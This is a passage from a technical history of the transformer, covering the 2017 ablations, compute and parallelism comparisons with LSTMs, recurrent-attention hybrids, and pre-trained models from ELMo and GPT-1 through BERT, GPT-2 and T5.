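| No label smoothing | 4.67 | 25.3 | 65 |

Several heads scored better than one, but the score hardly changed between 4 and 16 heads. The team held total computation constant in these runs, so more heads meant shorter keys. With 32 heads, each key had only 16 numbers, which may be why the score fell.

Shortening the keys alone also made the model worse. Some of the loss could come from having fewer parameters, but the model with the narrow feed-forward network had even fewer, 53 million, and still did better than the one with keys of 16 numbers. Vaswani and colleagues concluded that judging how well a query matches a key is hard, and that something more elaborate than a dot product might do it better, though GPT-3 still used the dot product.

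Changing the method for encoding positions made no visible difference. Larger models mostly did better, and removing dropout reduced translation quality more than using a single attention head. Label smoothing worsened perplexity but improved BLEU, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better translation.

The table gives a single score for each variant, so differences of two or three tenths of a BLEU point could be chance. The experiment also tests no variant without residual connections, layer normalisation, the feed-forward network or the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so it can't show that attention was all the model needed. It does show that the design tolerates many changes of size.

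### Who contributed what

The paper lists its eight authors in random order, credits them equally and notes what each did. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started testing the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first transformer models. Shazeer proposed the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the sinusoidal position encoding, which make up most of what is distinctive in the formulas above. Niki Parmar built, tuned and tested many variants. Llion Jones also tried variants, and was responsible for the first version of the code, for running the trained models efficiently and for the diagrams of attention weights. Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, then a student at the University of Toronto, wrote much of the library that replaced that code. According to the note, the new library greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

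Many of the transformer's parts came from earlier work. Residual connections came from a 2015 network for recognising images, layer normalisation from a 2016 paper, and the learned position vectors the team tried from ConvS2S. Other researchers had already used self-attention for reading comprehension and for summarising text, usually together with a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues claimed only to be the first to convert one sequence into another with self-attention alone, without recurrence or convolution. At a 2024 event that NVIDIA, the maker of the GPUs, hosted for the team, Jones recalled that they had arrived at this design partly by removing pieces of the model. They had wanted to see how much worse it would get, and were surprised when it got better.

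## Why the transformer displaced recurrent networks

The translation results of 2017 showed that a transformer could beat an LSTM, but not why. *Attention Is All You Need* gives three theoretical arguments for replacing recurrence with self-attention. Self-attention needs less arithmetic on short texts, a computer can do that arithmetic in parallel, and information passes through fewer steps between distant words.

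### Work, steps and distance

The table shows how the amount of computation in each kind of layer depends on the number of tokens, $n$, and the width of the vectors, $d$. The numerical examples use the base model's width, $d = 512$.

| | Self-attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | $n^2 d$ | $n d^2$ |
| – in a 50-token sentence | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| – in a 100,000-token document | 5.1 trillion | 26 billion |
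| Steps that must follow one another | a fixed number | $n$ |
| Longest path between two tokens | a fixed number | $n$ |

Self-attention compares every pair of tokens, using $d$ multiplications per pair, while a recurrent layer multiplies each token's vector by a $d \times d$ matrix. When $d$ is 512, the two need the same number of multiplications for a text of 512 tokens. Self-attention needs about a tenth as many as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but almost 200 times as many for a 100,000-token document.

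These formulas leave out part of the arithmetic. A full transformer layer has matrices with about $12d^2$ parameters. An LSTM layer of the same width has about $8d^2$, because its three gates and its new content each use two matrices. Each parameter requires one multiplication per token, so for the 50-token sentence the tenfold saving disappears and a transformer layer does about one and a half times as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer.

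The quadratic term also becomes dominant only at longer sequences than the table suggests. Kaplan and colleagues count $24d^2$ FLOP per token for the matrices in a decoder-only layer and $2nd$ for attention between positions. The two are equal at $n = 12d$, which is about 6,100 tokens at width 512. At that width, attention between positions in the 100,000-token document takes 16 times as much arithmetic as everything else in the layer. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the two are equal only at about 147,000 tokens, so the quadratic term added little computation for the language models of 2020.

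Processing tokens in parallel mattered more. Vaswani and colleagues used training batches of 25,000 tokens, which could hold 500 sentences of 50 tokens each. An LSTM layer processes such a batch in 50 consecutive steps, and in each step it can multiply its hidden-state matrix by at most 500 vectors, one per sentence. A transformer layer multiplies each of its matrices by all 25,000 vectors in one operation, so the GPU does far more computation for each parameter it fetches from memory. The gap widens with longer texts. Training has to keep intermediate results for every token until the gradient is computed, so fewer long texts fit into memory together, and a recurrent layer can only work in parallel across separate texts. With one 100,000-token document in memory, an LSTM layer would multiply the same matrix by a single vector 100,000 times in a row.

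In recurrent networks, the gradient fades as it travels between distant words. Self-attention avoids this by connecting any two words directly. Like the transformer, the convolutional translation models of the time could process all positions in parallel, but with filters three tokens wide they needed at least four layers to connect the ends of a 50-word sentence, even if the filters skipped tokens to reach further.

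For very long texts, Vaswani and colleagues suggested letting each token attend only to a neighbourhood of $r$ positions. This reduces the work to $rnd$ but lengthens the longest path to $n/r$. They left this idea for later research. They also did not test any of their three arguments separately.

### How much context an LSTM uses

Kaplan and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence in 2020 by training LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens, and comparing their loss at different positions. On tokens near the beginning, the LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters. But the LSTMs' loss levelled off after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving as they had more text to draw on. Larger transformers also improved faster along the text, which suggests they recognised patterns in it sooner.

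This fits the argument about distance, although a memory that is too small would produce the same result as a fading gradient. The LSTMs in the comparison also lacked the attention that translation systems had added to theirs, so the comparison tests the effect of having attention as much as the difference between transformers and recurrent networks.

Using distant text was essential to GPT-3. A prompt with several worked examples can run to hundreds of tokens, and a model that gains almost nothing from text more than 100 tokens back would probably learn little from the first examples.

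### An advantage that grows with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute transformers and LSTMs need to reach the same loss. They trained transformers with roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters and one-layer LSTMs with roughly 1.6 to 20.5 million, using the same web text and 40 training tokens per parameter. They tuned the step size separately for each architecture. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones at every size they tried.

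Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model has some loss. The team put this floor at 1.9 and fitted the rest of the loss as a power of the compute $C$:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.067}$$

Ten times as much compute removes 19 percent of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200) and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 (a perplexity of about 80). The fitted curves give a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017.

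The two exponents imply that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as $C^{0.28}$, so it nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute budget grows tenfold. A company with thousands of graphics cards therefore gains more from the same published design than a university group with one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. Small experiments can also understate the importance of such an invention. The transformer was more useful to OpenAI, which planned to keep increasing its budgets, than any test on a small model would have suggested.

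Most later improvements to the transformer did not have this effect. When the team undid four of them, including newer position encodings and normalisation, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, and its exponent was almost the same, at 0.089. So the 2017 design already had most of the advantage over the LSTM.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that rising compute budgets would have made the transformer hard to overlook. With 2026 levels of compute, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. This is speculation, but it follows from the fitted curves if they hold at that scale.

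It is uncertain whether they do. GPT-3 is about 6,000 times the size of the largest transformer in the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total gain from all algorithmic improvements by 2023 then ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, with a central estimate of 3,360-fold. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers. The estimate for 2017 also changed between versions of the paper. Forethought quotes figures of 6, 28 and 91 from an earlier version, instead of 7.9, 29 and 77.

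The design of the experiment could bias the result in either direction. The training sequences had only 128 tokens, so they barely reached the part of the text where Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs falling behind, which probably understates the transformer's advantage. On the other hand, the LSTM's gradient travelled back through only 32 tokens, a setting the team took from a 2017 study, and there is little research on how best to scale up an LSTM. In one test, removing dropout lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so changing other settings may improve it further. The experiment provides good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with compute over the range tested. The factor of 77 is a rough estimate, and any figure for models the size of GPT-3 is little more than a guess.

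### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

The LSTM lost, but recurrence itself did not have to be slow to train. Suppose a layer updates its memory by the rule

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + b_t$$

and computes $a_t$ and $b_t$ without using the previous hidden state. Two steps in a row then give

$$h_t = (a_t \odot a_{t-1}) \odot h_{t-2} + (a_t \odot b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. A 50-token sentence takes about 6 rounds instead of 50 steps, and a 100,000-token document about 17. The LSTM's memory cell already had this form, but its gates depended on the previous hidden state, which forced the computer to go through the tokens in order.

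State-space models such as Mamba (2023) use updates of this kind. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the use of such gates for parallel training to work from 2017. The basic idea was thus available when the transformer appeared, but it took years to turn it into competitive large language models.

One of these models, xLSTM, descends directly from the LSTM, and LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter helped develop it. It replaces the LSTM's memory vector with a matrix and drops the dependence on the previous hidden state. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers built like Meta's Llama 2 in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every compute budget in this range.

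The xLSTM's gain came from needing less compute to process the same text. When each model had the best size for its compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters reached about the same loss. But the main runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, on which attention takes up a noticeable share of a transformer's compute. An xLSTM could use that share for more layers or greater width. At longer contexts, the best transformer for a given budget became smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size. An xLSTM would have saved almost no compute on the 50-word sentences of 2017.

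xLSTM was also faster to run. After a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it produced its first token in 30 to 50 percent less time than a transformer of the same size. The time for each further token did not depend on the length of the prompt, and the largest xLSTM took less time per token than the smallest transformer.

Beck and colleagues measured only loss and single-GPU speed, not performance on tasks. Three of the five researchers, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. Still, their experiment covers models more than 200 times larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues, and its results make it hard to argue that a competitive language model needs attention to reach a low loss.

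### Hybrids

Because loss is averaged over all tokens, it can hide a model's weakness in the few cases that require recalling an exact detail. A recurrent layer compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. Merrill and colleagues tested recall with short programs that stored a list of bits, one of which the model then had to supply. Transformers were almost always right. Purely recurrent models scored 83 percent with 64 bits and 68 percent with 128, where guessing would have scored about 50.

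In another test, the programs changed the values of variables many times and the model had to give a final value. The transformers' accuracy dropped quickly as the number of changes grew, while the recurrent models stayed nearly perfect. When a task combined both difficulties, both the transformers and the recurrent models failed on the harder versions, but a hybrid with recurrent and attention layers stayed nearly perfect.

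The recurrent layers in these models were a version of Gated DeltaNet. Their memory is a matrix $S$, which they update and read with keys, values and queries:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

Without $\alpha_t$ and the bracket, this is the fast-weight memory that Schmidhuber traces to 1991. The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes older content fade. The bracket changes only the content stored under the current key. It keeps that content when $\beta_t$ is near 0, erases it at ½ and reverses its sign near 1. Reversing the sign helps the layer follow a value that switches back and forth. The idea of changing the content under a key before writing new content there comes from the 2021 paper by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber.

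To test a hybrid at a realistic size, Merrill and colleagues took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Three quarters of its attention layers could attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, much as Vaswani and colleagues had suggested for long texts. The team replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept most other settings the same and trained the new model on a similar amount of text, almost 6 trillion tokens.

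The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer training tokens, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with 49 percent fewer. After the first stage of training, it scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in writing code (17.1 against 19.6). After further training, it scored slightly higher in both. On a test of finding and using information in texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against Olmo 3's 70.9, after both models were adapted to long texts in the same way.

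The team also trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The hybrids used data more efficiently, but the scaling exponents of the three designs were statistically indistinguishable. According to the fitted curves, a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, which is far beyond the range of the experiment. With $10^{22}$ FLOP of compute, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The hybrid's advantage over the transformer is therefore modest, still uncertain at large scale, and much smaller than the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

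Hybrids save much more memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, one ordinary multi-head attention layer in the Olmo 3 design stores 512 megabytes of keys and values, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte regardless of the text's length. At a million tokens, the attention layer would need about 16 gigabytes. These savings help companies that serve many users at once.

Several developers of open models have made the change. The table includes the hybrid from *Olmo Hybrid*, models from NVIDIA and Alibaba, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists the layers of the NVIDIA and Alibaba models, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives those of Kimi K3.

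| Model | Recurrent layers | Full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H 8B (NVIDIA) | 24 | 4 |
| Nemotron-H 56B (NVIDIA) | 54 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 69 | 24 |

The three-to-one ratio has some experimental support. According to *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), when Moonshot's researchers built the smaller Kimi Linear, they found that this ratio performed best among those they compared at equal compute, although one to one came close. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares three kinds of recurrent layer in models with 31.6 billion parameters, but all of them keep a few full-attention layers.

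Kimi K3 has no position encodings, as Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Its recurrent layers already process tokens in order. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model as the first open one with 2.8 trillion parameters, so such a design can work at the largest scale.

It is unclear how much the recurrent layers contribute to K3's quality. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that, according to Moonshot, training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model, but the company attributes this to several changes, including better data. The companies behind the leading closed models mostly keep their architectures secret, so outsiders cannot tell how common hybrids are among those models.

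These models contradict the claim that only a pure transformer could reach such a level, but they don't prove that a recurrent network could have taken the transformer's place in 2017, because they also depend on later inventions. All of the larger hybrids still contain full attention and keep much of the rest of the transformer, including its feed-forward networks and residual connections.

### The hardware lottery

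The transformer may have won because it suited the machines of its time. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced that term for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas that fit badly can look like failures for years. Hooker argues that specialised chips worsen this problem by making other ideas harder to try.

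The transformer may well have displaced recurrent networks because it suits GPUs so well. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could now lock the field into using them. Its example of a neglected alternative is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another.

One reply, made in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), is that researchers can also shape hardware. They can help create a market for chips that are not yet widely available by writing algorithms for them, or they can design chips and algorithms together. Better software can also change which ideas look good on existing chips. For example, modern recurrent networks became competitive on ordinary GPUs after researchers changed the update rule and wrote efficient programs for it.

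The measurements also show that hardware can directly explain only part of the transformer's success. Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, not hours, so their result leaves out the time a GPU sits idle between an LSTM's steps. Kaplan and colleagues compared models of equal size and found that the LSTM was weaker on later tokens, a difference that is also separate from speed. The transformer needed less arithmetic to reach a given loss and also did that arithmetic faster.

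These experiments cannot remove the indirect effect of hardware on research effort. Transformers ran well on GPUs, so far more people worked on them, and even then it took years to find good methods for scaling them up. Nobody has spent comparable effort on the LSTM, so its best possible performance at large scale remains unknown.

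## Pre-training on unlabelled text, 2018 to 2019

The transformer of 2017 learned to translate by training on millions of sentences paired with human translations. Few other language tasks had so much labelled data. RTE, a standard test of entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), had about 2,500 labelled examples. Researchers also tended to design a separate network for each task, such as an eight-layer LSTM to work out who did what to whom in a sentence, or a network with attention between question and passage to find answers.

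Unlabelled text was abundant. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, produces about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. A language model can learn from this text without labels because the text already contains the tokens the model has to predict. If pre-training gave a network general knowledge of language, a few thousand labelled examples might be enough for each task.

### ELMo and ULMFiT

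Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, tried this with recurrent networks. Their system, ELMo, contains two LSTM language models, one that predicts the next word and one that runs backwards and predicts the previous word. They trained both on about 30 million sentences and then, for most tasks, briefly on the task's own text without its labels. After that they froze the parameters. For word $k$ of a sentence, ELMo produces the vector

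$$\text{ELMo}_k = \gamma\,(s_0 h_{k,0} + s_1 h_{k,1} + s_2 h_{k,2})$$

where $h_{k,0}$ describes the word by itself and $h_{k,1}$ and $h_{k,2}$ are the states of the two LSTM layers, forward and backward joined together. A separate network for each task takes this vector as an extra input and learns the weights $s$ and the scale $\gamma$.

An ordinary embedding gives "play" the same vector in every sentence. ELMo's vector for "play" was closest to sentences about the theatre when the word appeared in a sentence about a Broadway production, and to sentences about sport when it appeared in one about baseball. Adding ELMo to existing networks gave the best published results on all six tasks the team tried. On the who-did-what task, a network with ELMo also needed less labelled data, doing about as well with 1 percent of the examples as the same network without ELMo did with 10 percent.

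But ELMo still needed a specially designed network on top. ULMFiT, which Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published the same year, avoided much of that design work by fine-tuning the pre-trained LSTM itself to classify texts.

### GPT-1

In June 2018 OpenAI applied the same idea to a transformer. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, described the model now known as GPT-1. It was a decoder-only transformer, a design Liu and colleagues had introduced that January, with 12 layers, 12 heads and a width of 768. The formula $12nd^2$ gives 85 million parameters, and the embeddings of about 40,000 tokens add 31 million.

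The model learned to predict the next token from up to 512 earlier ones. OpenAI trained it on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. The dataset used to train ELMo was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled, and the OpenAI team wanted long stretches of continuous text. After 100 passes through the books, the model had a perplexity of 18.4.

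For fine-tuning, the team took the last layer's vector at the final token, $h$, and added one new matrix, $W_y$, that turns it into probabilities for the task's labels:

$$P(y) = \text{softmax}(h W_y)$$

With three possible labels, $W_y$ has 768 × 3 = 2,304 parameters. Only these and the embeddings of a few special tokens had to be learned from scratch. Training adjusted all the model's parameters, usually in three passes through the labelled data. The loss was the error on the labels plus half the next-token loss.

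The pre-trained model could read only a single sequence of tokens, so Radford and colleagues rewrote each task as one.

| Task | Sequence given to the model | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text | The text | Probabilities for the labels |
| Entailment | First sentence, separator, second sentence | Probabilities for "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" |
| Comparing two sentences | Both sentences with a separator, once in each order | Adds the two final vectors, then scores the sum |
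| Multiple choice | Passage, question, separator and one answer, repeated for each answer | Scores each sequence and applies a softmax to the scores |

GPT-1 got the best published score on 9 of 12 data sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for CoLA, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze (choosing the right ending for a story) | 77.6 | 86.5 |
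| RACE (school exam questions about a passage) | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| MNLI (entailment, 392,000 labelled examples) | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| RTE (entailment, 2,500 labelled examples) | 61.7 | 56.0 |

RTE has only two labels, so 56 percent is not much better than guessing. Pre-training had not removed the need for labelled data.

A further experiment separated the effect of pre-training from that of the architecture. The full model, a pre-trained transformer, averaged 74.7 across eight tasks, compared with 69.1 for a pre-trained LSTM and 59.9 for a transformer without pre-training. Pre-training therefore added 14.8 points, and using a transformer instead of an LSTM added 5.6. The second difference may partly reflect size, because the LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units and the team did not match its size to the transformer's.

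Radford and colleagues also tried the model without fine-tuning. To judge a film review, they added the word "very" to the end of it and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Results from methods like this improved steadily during pre-training.

### BERT

The decoder's mask hides later words, so GPT-1's vector for "bank" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" contains nothing about the river. In *BERT*, published in October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google argued that this was a serious handicap for tasks such as finding an answer in a passage. They used the transformer's encoder, which has no such mask.

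BERT learns by filling in missing words rather than predicting the next token, which an encoder can already see. The program that prepares the training data picks 15 percent of the tokens at random. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a special mask token 80 percent of the time, replaces it with a random word 10 percent of the time (for example, "my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10 percent. The model always has to predict "hairy" at that position.

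The random and unchanged words are included because the mask token never appears in later tasks. Any word in the input may have been replaced, so the model has to keep a useful vector for every word. The mixture made little difference to fine-tuned models. The team's mixture scored 84.2 on MNLI, and masking every time scored 84.3.

In its second training task, BERT was given two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the original text, which it did half the time. For example, "The man went to the store" might be followed by a sentence about buying milk or by an unrelated one about penguins.

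The smaller version, BERT Base, had 110 million parameters and was designed to be about the same size as GPT-1. BERT Large had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 340 million parameters. Both were pre-trained on BooksCorpus and the English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words in all. The next table compares them with GPT-1 on GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI, CoLA and RTE.

| Test | GPT-1 | BERT Base | BERT Large |
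|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| CoLA | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average of eight tests | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

BERT was trained on four times as much text as GPT-1, so the team also trained a left-to-right version of BERT Base on the same text as the original. It scored 82.1 on MNLI, compared with 83.9 for a version that saw the words on both sides (neither had the second training task). The difference was much larger on SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. The F1 score, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the marked words match the right answer, was 77.8 for the left-to-right model and 87.9 for the other. So seeing the words on both sides accounted for much of the gain, at least for this kind of task.

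For SQuAD, BERT needs only two new vectors, $S$ and $E$. If $T_i$ is the last layer's vector for token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

and the same formula with $E$ finds the end. Seven BERT models together, with extra practice on another set of questions, reached an F1 of 93.2, while people scored 91.2. That does not mean BERT read better than people. When a newer version of the test added questions that the paragraph did not answer, BERT scored 83.1 and people 89.5.

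Larger models also did better on small data sets, where they might have been expected to memorise the few examples instead of learning from them. On a paraphrase test with 3,600 labelled examples, accuracy rose from 79.8 percent with three layers to 86.7 percent with twelve and 87.8 percent in BERT Large.

BERT suits classification because it gives one prediction for each token or one for the whole text, but it is poorly suited to generating text. Generation requires choosing each word before the following ones exist, while BERT was trained to fill gaps that almost always had words on both sides. Each new word would also change the vectors of all the earlier ones, so the model would have to process the whole text again. A decoder avoids this because new words don't change the earlier vectors.

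### BERT in Google Search

Google began using BERT for English-language searches in the United States on 25 October 2019 (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*). According to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, BERT would help with one in ten of these searches. Google also used it in about two dozen countries to choose featured snippets, the short extracts shown above the search results to answer a question.

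One of Google's examples was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The old system overlooked the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. With BERT, Search found pages for Brazilians going to the United States. But for "what state is south of Nebraska", the new system suggested a community called South Nebraska. Google gave hand-picked examples and no measurements, so the overall improvement is hard to judge.

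Some of the models needed so much computing power that Google had to run them on its latest TPU chips, which it had never before used to serve search results. The transformer had thus reached a mass audience before GPT-3 existed. By around 2022, Google's *How AI powers great search results* said that BERT played a critical role in almost every English query. But like the network behind Google Translate, BERT could do only the job Google had trained it for.

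### GPT-2

OpenAI kept the decoder and next-token prediction but enlarged the model and the training set. In February 2019 it presented GPT-2, which had 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and 1.5 billion parameters, but at first it withheld the weights. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) compared GPT-2 with three smaller versions, the smallest about the size of GPT-1. All four could read 1,024 tokens at a time, twice as many as GPT-1. Their tokens were built from bytes, so the models could process any string of characters without a marker for unknown words.

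The team found that much of Common Crawl was unintelligible, so they relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to select web pages. They collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. The resulting data set, WebText, had 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests used text from it.

Radford and colleagues claimed that such a model could do tasks zero-shot, with no fine-tuning at all. A translation system learns the probability of an output given an input. A general system also has to know which task to do, and ordinary text can supply that information:

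$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input},\ \text{task})$$

Many web pages demonstrate tasks by accident. One page in WebText quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" To predict the last word there, a model has to translate. A perfect language model would therefore be able to do every task that its training text demonstrates. Researchers had to test whether a real model could predict text well enough to do these tasks too.

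| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA), accuracy | 63.2% | 59.2%, best earlier system |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas), accuracy | 70.7% | About 64%, best earlier system |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA), F1 | 55 | 89, people |
| Summaries of news articles, average ROUGE | 21.4 | 21.0, three random sentences from the article |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 33.5, best system trained without translated pairs |
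| Factual questions without a source text, accuracy | 4.1% | 30–50%, systems that look up documents |

GPT-2 did best on tasks close to predicting text, and it set records on seven of eight language-modelling data sets without training on any of them. On the eighth, the shuffled sentences that ELMo had learned from, its perplexity was 42, worse than the record of 22. Its LAMBADA result depended partly on the team barring very common words as answers. Without that rule, accuracy was 52.7 percent.

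On the CoQA question-answering test, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on 127,000 examples. But it often used crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. When asked for the largest American state by land area, it answered California. To get summaries, the team put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article. The summaries mixed up details such as the number of cars in a crash, but the model did respond to the hint, since its summary score fell to 15.0 without it. The team called zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice.

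The translation and factual-question prompts also contained worked examples, so those tests were few-shot in the terminology later used for GPT-3. Any skill in French was still surprising, because the team had tried to remove non-English pages and WebText contained only about 10 megabytes of French.

Contamination could have explained the good results, since a model trained on millions of web pages may have seen the test passages. The team searched WebText for eight-word runs from the test sets and found an average of 3.2 percent of them, compared with 5.9 percent in the test sets' own official training sets. Leaving out every overlapping LAMBADA passage lowered accuracy only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain most of the LAMBADA score, although this check would miss reworded passages.

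GPT-2, the largest model, answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest. Even at that size, it had not learned all it could from WebText, and its predictions on unseen pages were still improving with more training.

### T5: every task as text

By late 2019 there were many competing methods of pre-training, and they differed in so many ways that they were difficult to compare. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) put every task into one format to make a fair comparison possible. Their model, T5, always takes text as input and produces text as output. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should write "Das ist gut." Given two sentences, the first of which entails the second, it should write "entailment". The model could also write something that wasn't one of the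 possible labels, which would count as wrong, but the team never saw this happen. They also converted similarity ratings to text, rounding 2.57 to the string "2.6".

Unlike GPT-2, T5 was fine-tuned on each task, and it used both the encoder and the decoder of the 2017 transformer. Because every task shared the same format, the team could keep the model, loss and training procedure fixed while changing one thing at a time, such as the pre-training task or the data. They acknowledged that this method can miss changes that only work well together, but testing every combination would have taken too much computation.

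T5's standard pre-training task removed short stretches of text. "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" became "Thank you (gap 1) me to your party (gap 2) week", and the model had to write "for inviting" and "last", each after a marker for its gap. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that removing stretches like this worked best as a pre-training task. The text came from C4, a cleaned-up 750-gigabyte extract of Common Crawl. The cleaning rules were simple. One removed any page with a curly bracket, because that usually meant computer code.

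The team also fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter version of the model with and without pre-training:

| Task | With pre-training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average | 83.28 | 66.22 |
| SQuAD, exactly right answers (%) | 80.88 | 50.31 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-2 | 19.24 | 17.60 |
| English to Romanian, BLEU | 27.65 | 24.04 |
| English to German, BLEU | 26.98 | 25.86 |
| English to French, BLEU | 39.82 | 39.77 |

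Pre-training greatly improved question answering but made no real difference to English-French translation, which had tens of millions of labelled sentence pairs. The pre-training text was all English, which probably limited the gains in translation. Even so, the transformer alone was enough for translation, the task its inventors had tested it on, while many other tasks also needed pre-training.

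### Models to download

Google pre-trained BERT Large on 16 Cloud TPUs, with four chips each, for four days, or about 1,500 TPU-hours. Anyone starting from the finished model could reproduce any result in the paper in at most one hour on a single Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a GPU. Devlin and colleagues published their code and trained parameters, so thousands of people who could not have paid for the pre-training could use the model.

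Peters and colleagues had already released ELMo, and Raffel and colleagues released T5 along with its data. BERT's encoder was based on code from Tensor2Tensor, the library that Kaiser had announced in 2017. The company Hugging Face collected BERT, GPT-2 and other models in a library that it named Transformers in 2019. Programmers could switch between the models with few changes to their code. These releases spread the architecture among programmers, though most of them still needed labelled examples to build a useful product with it.

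### What GPT-2 costs now

Training a model to GPT-2's level has become much cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put the original cost at about 43,000 dollars, for 32 TPU chips over seven days. He later reported beating GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, for about 73 dollars (quoted in Willison, 2026, on 31 January). By 14 March the record had fallen to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects automatically. That run would cost about 40 dollars at the same hourly price.

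Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* attributes the fall in cost to better chips, software, training methods and data. Some of the later gains came from AI agents. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, cites speedups from automated research on Karpathy's nanochat project as evidence that AI can contribute to AI research.

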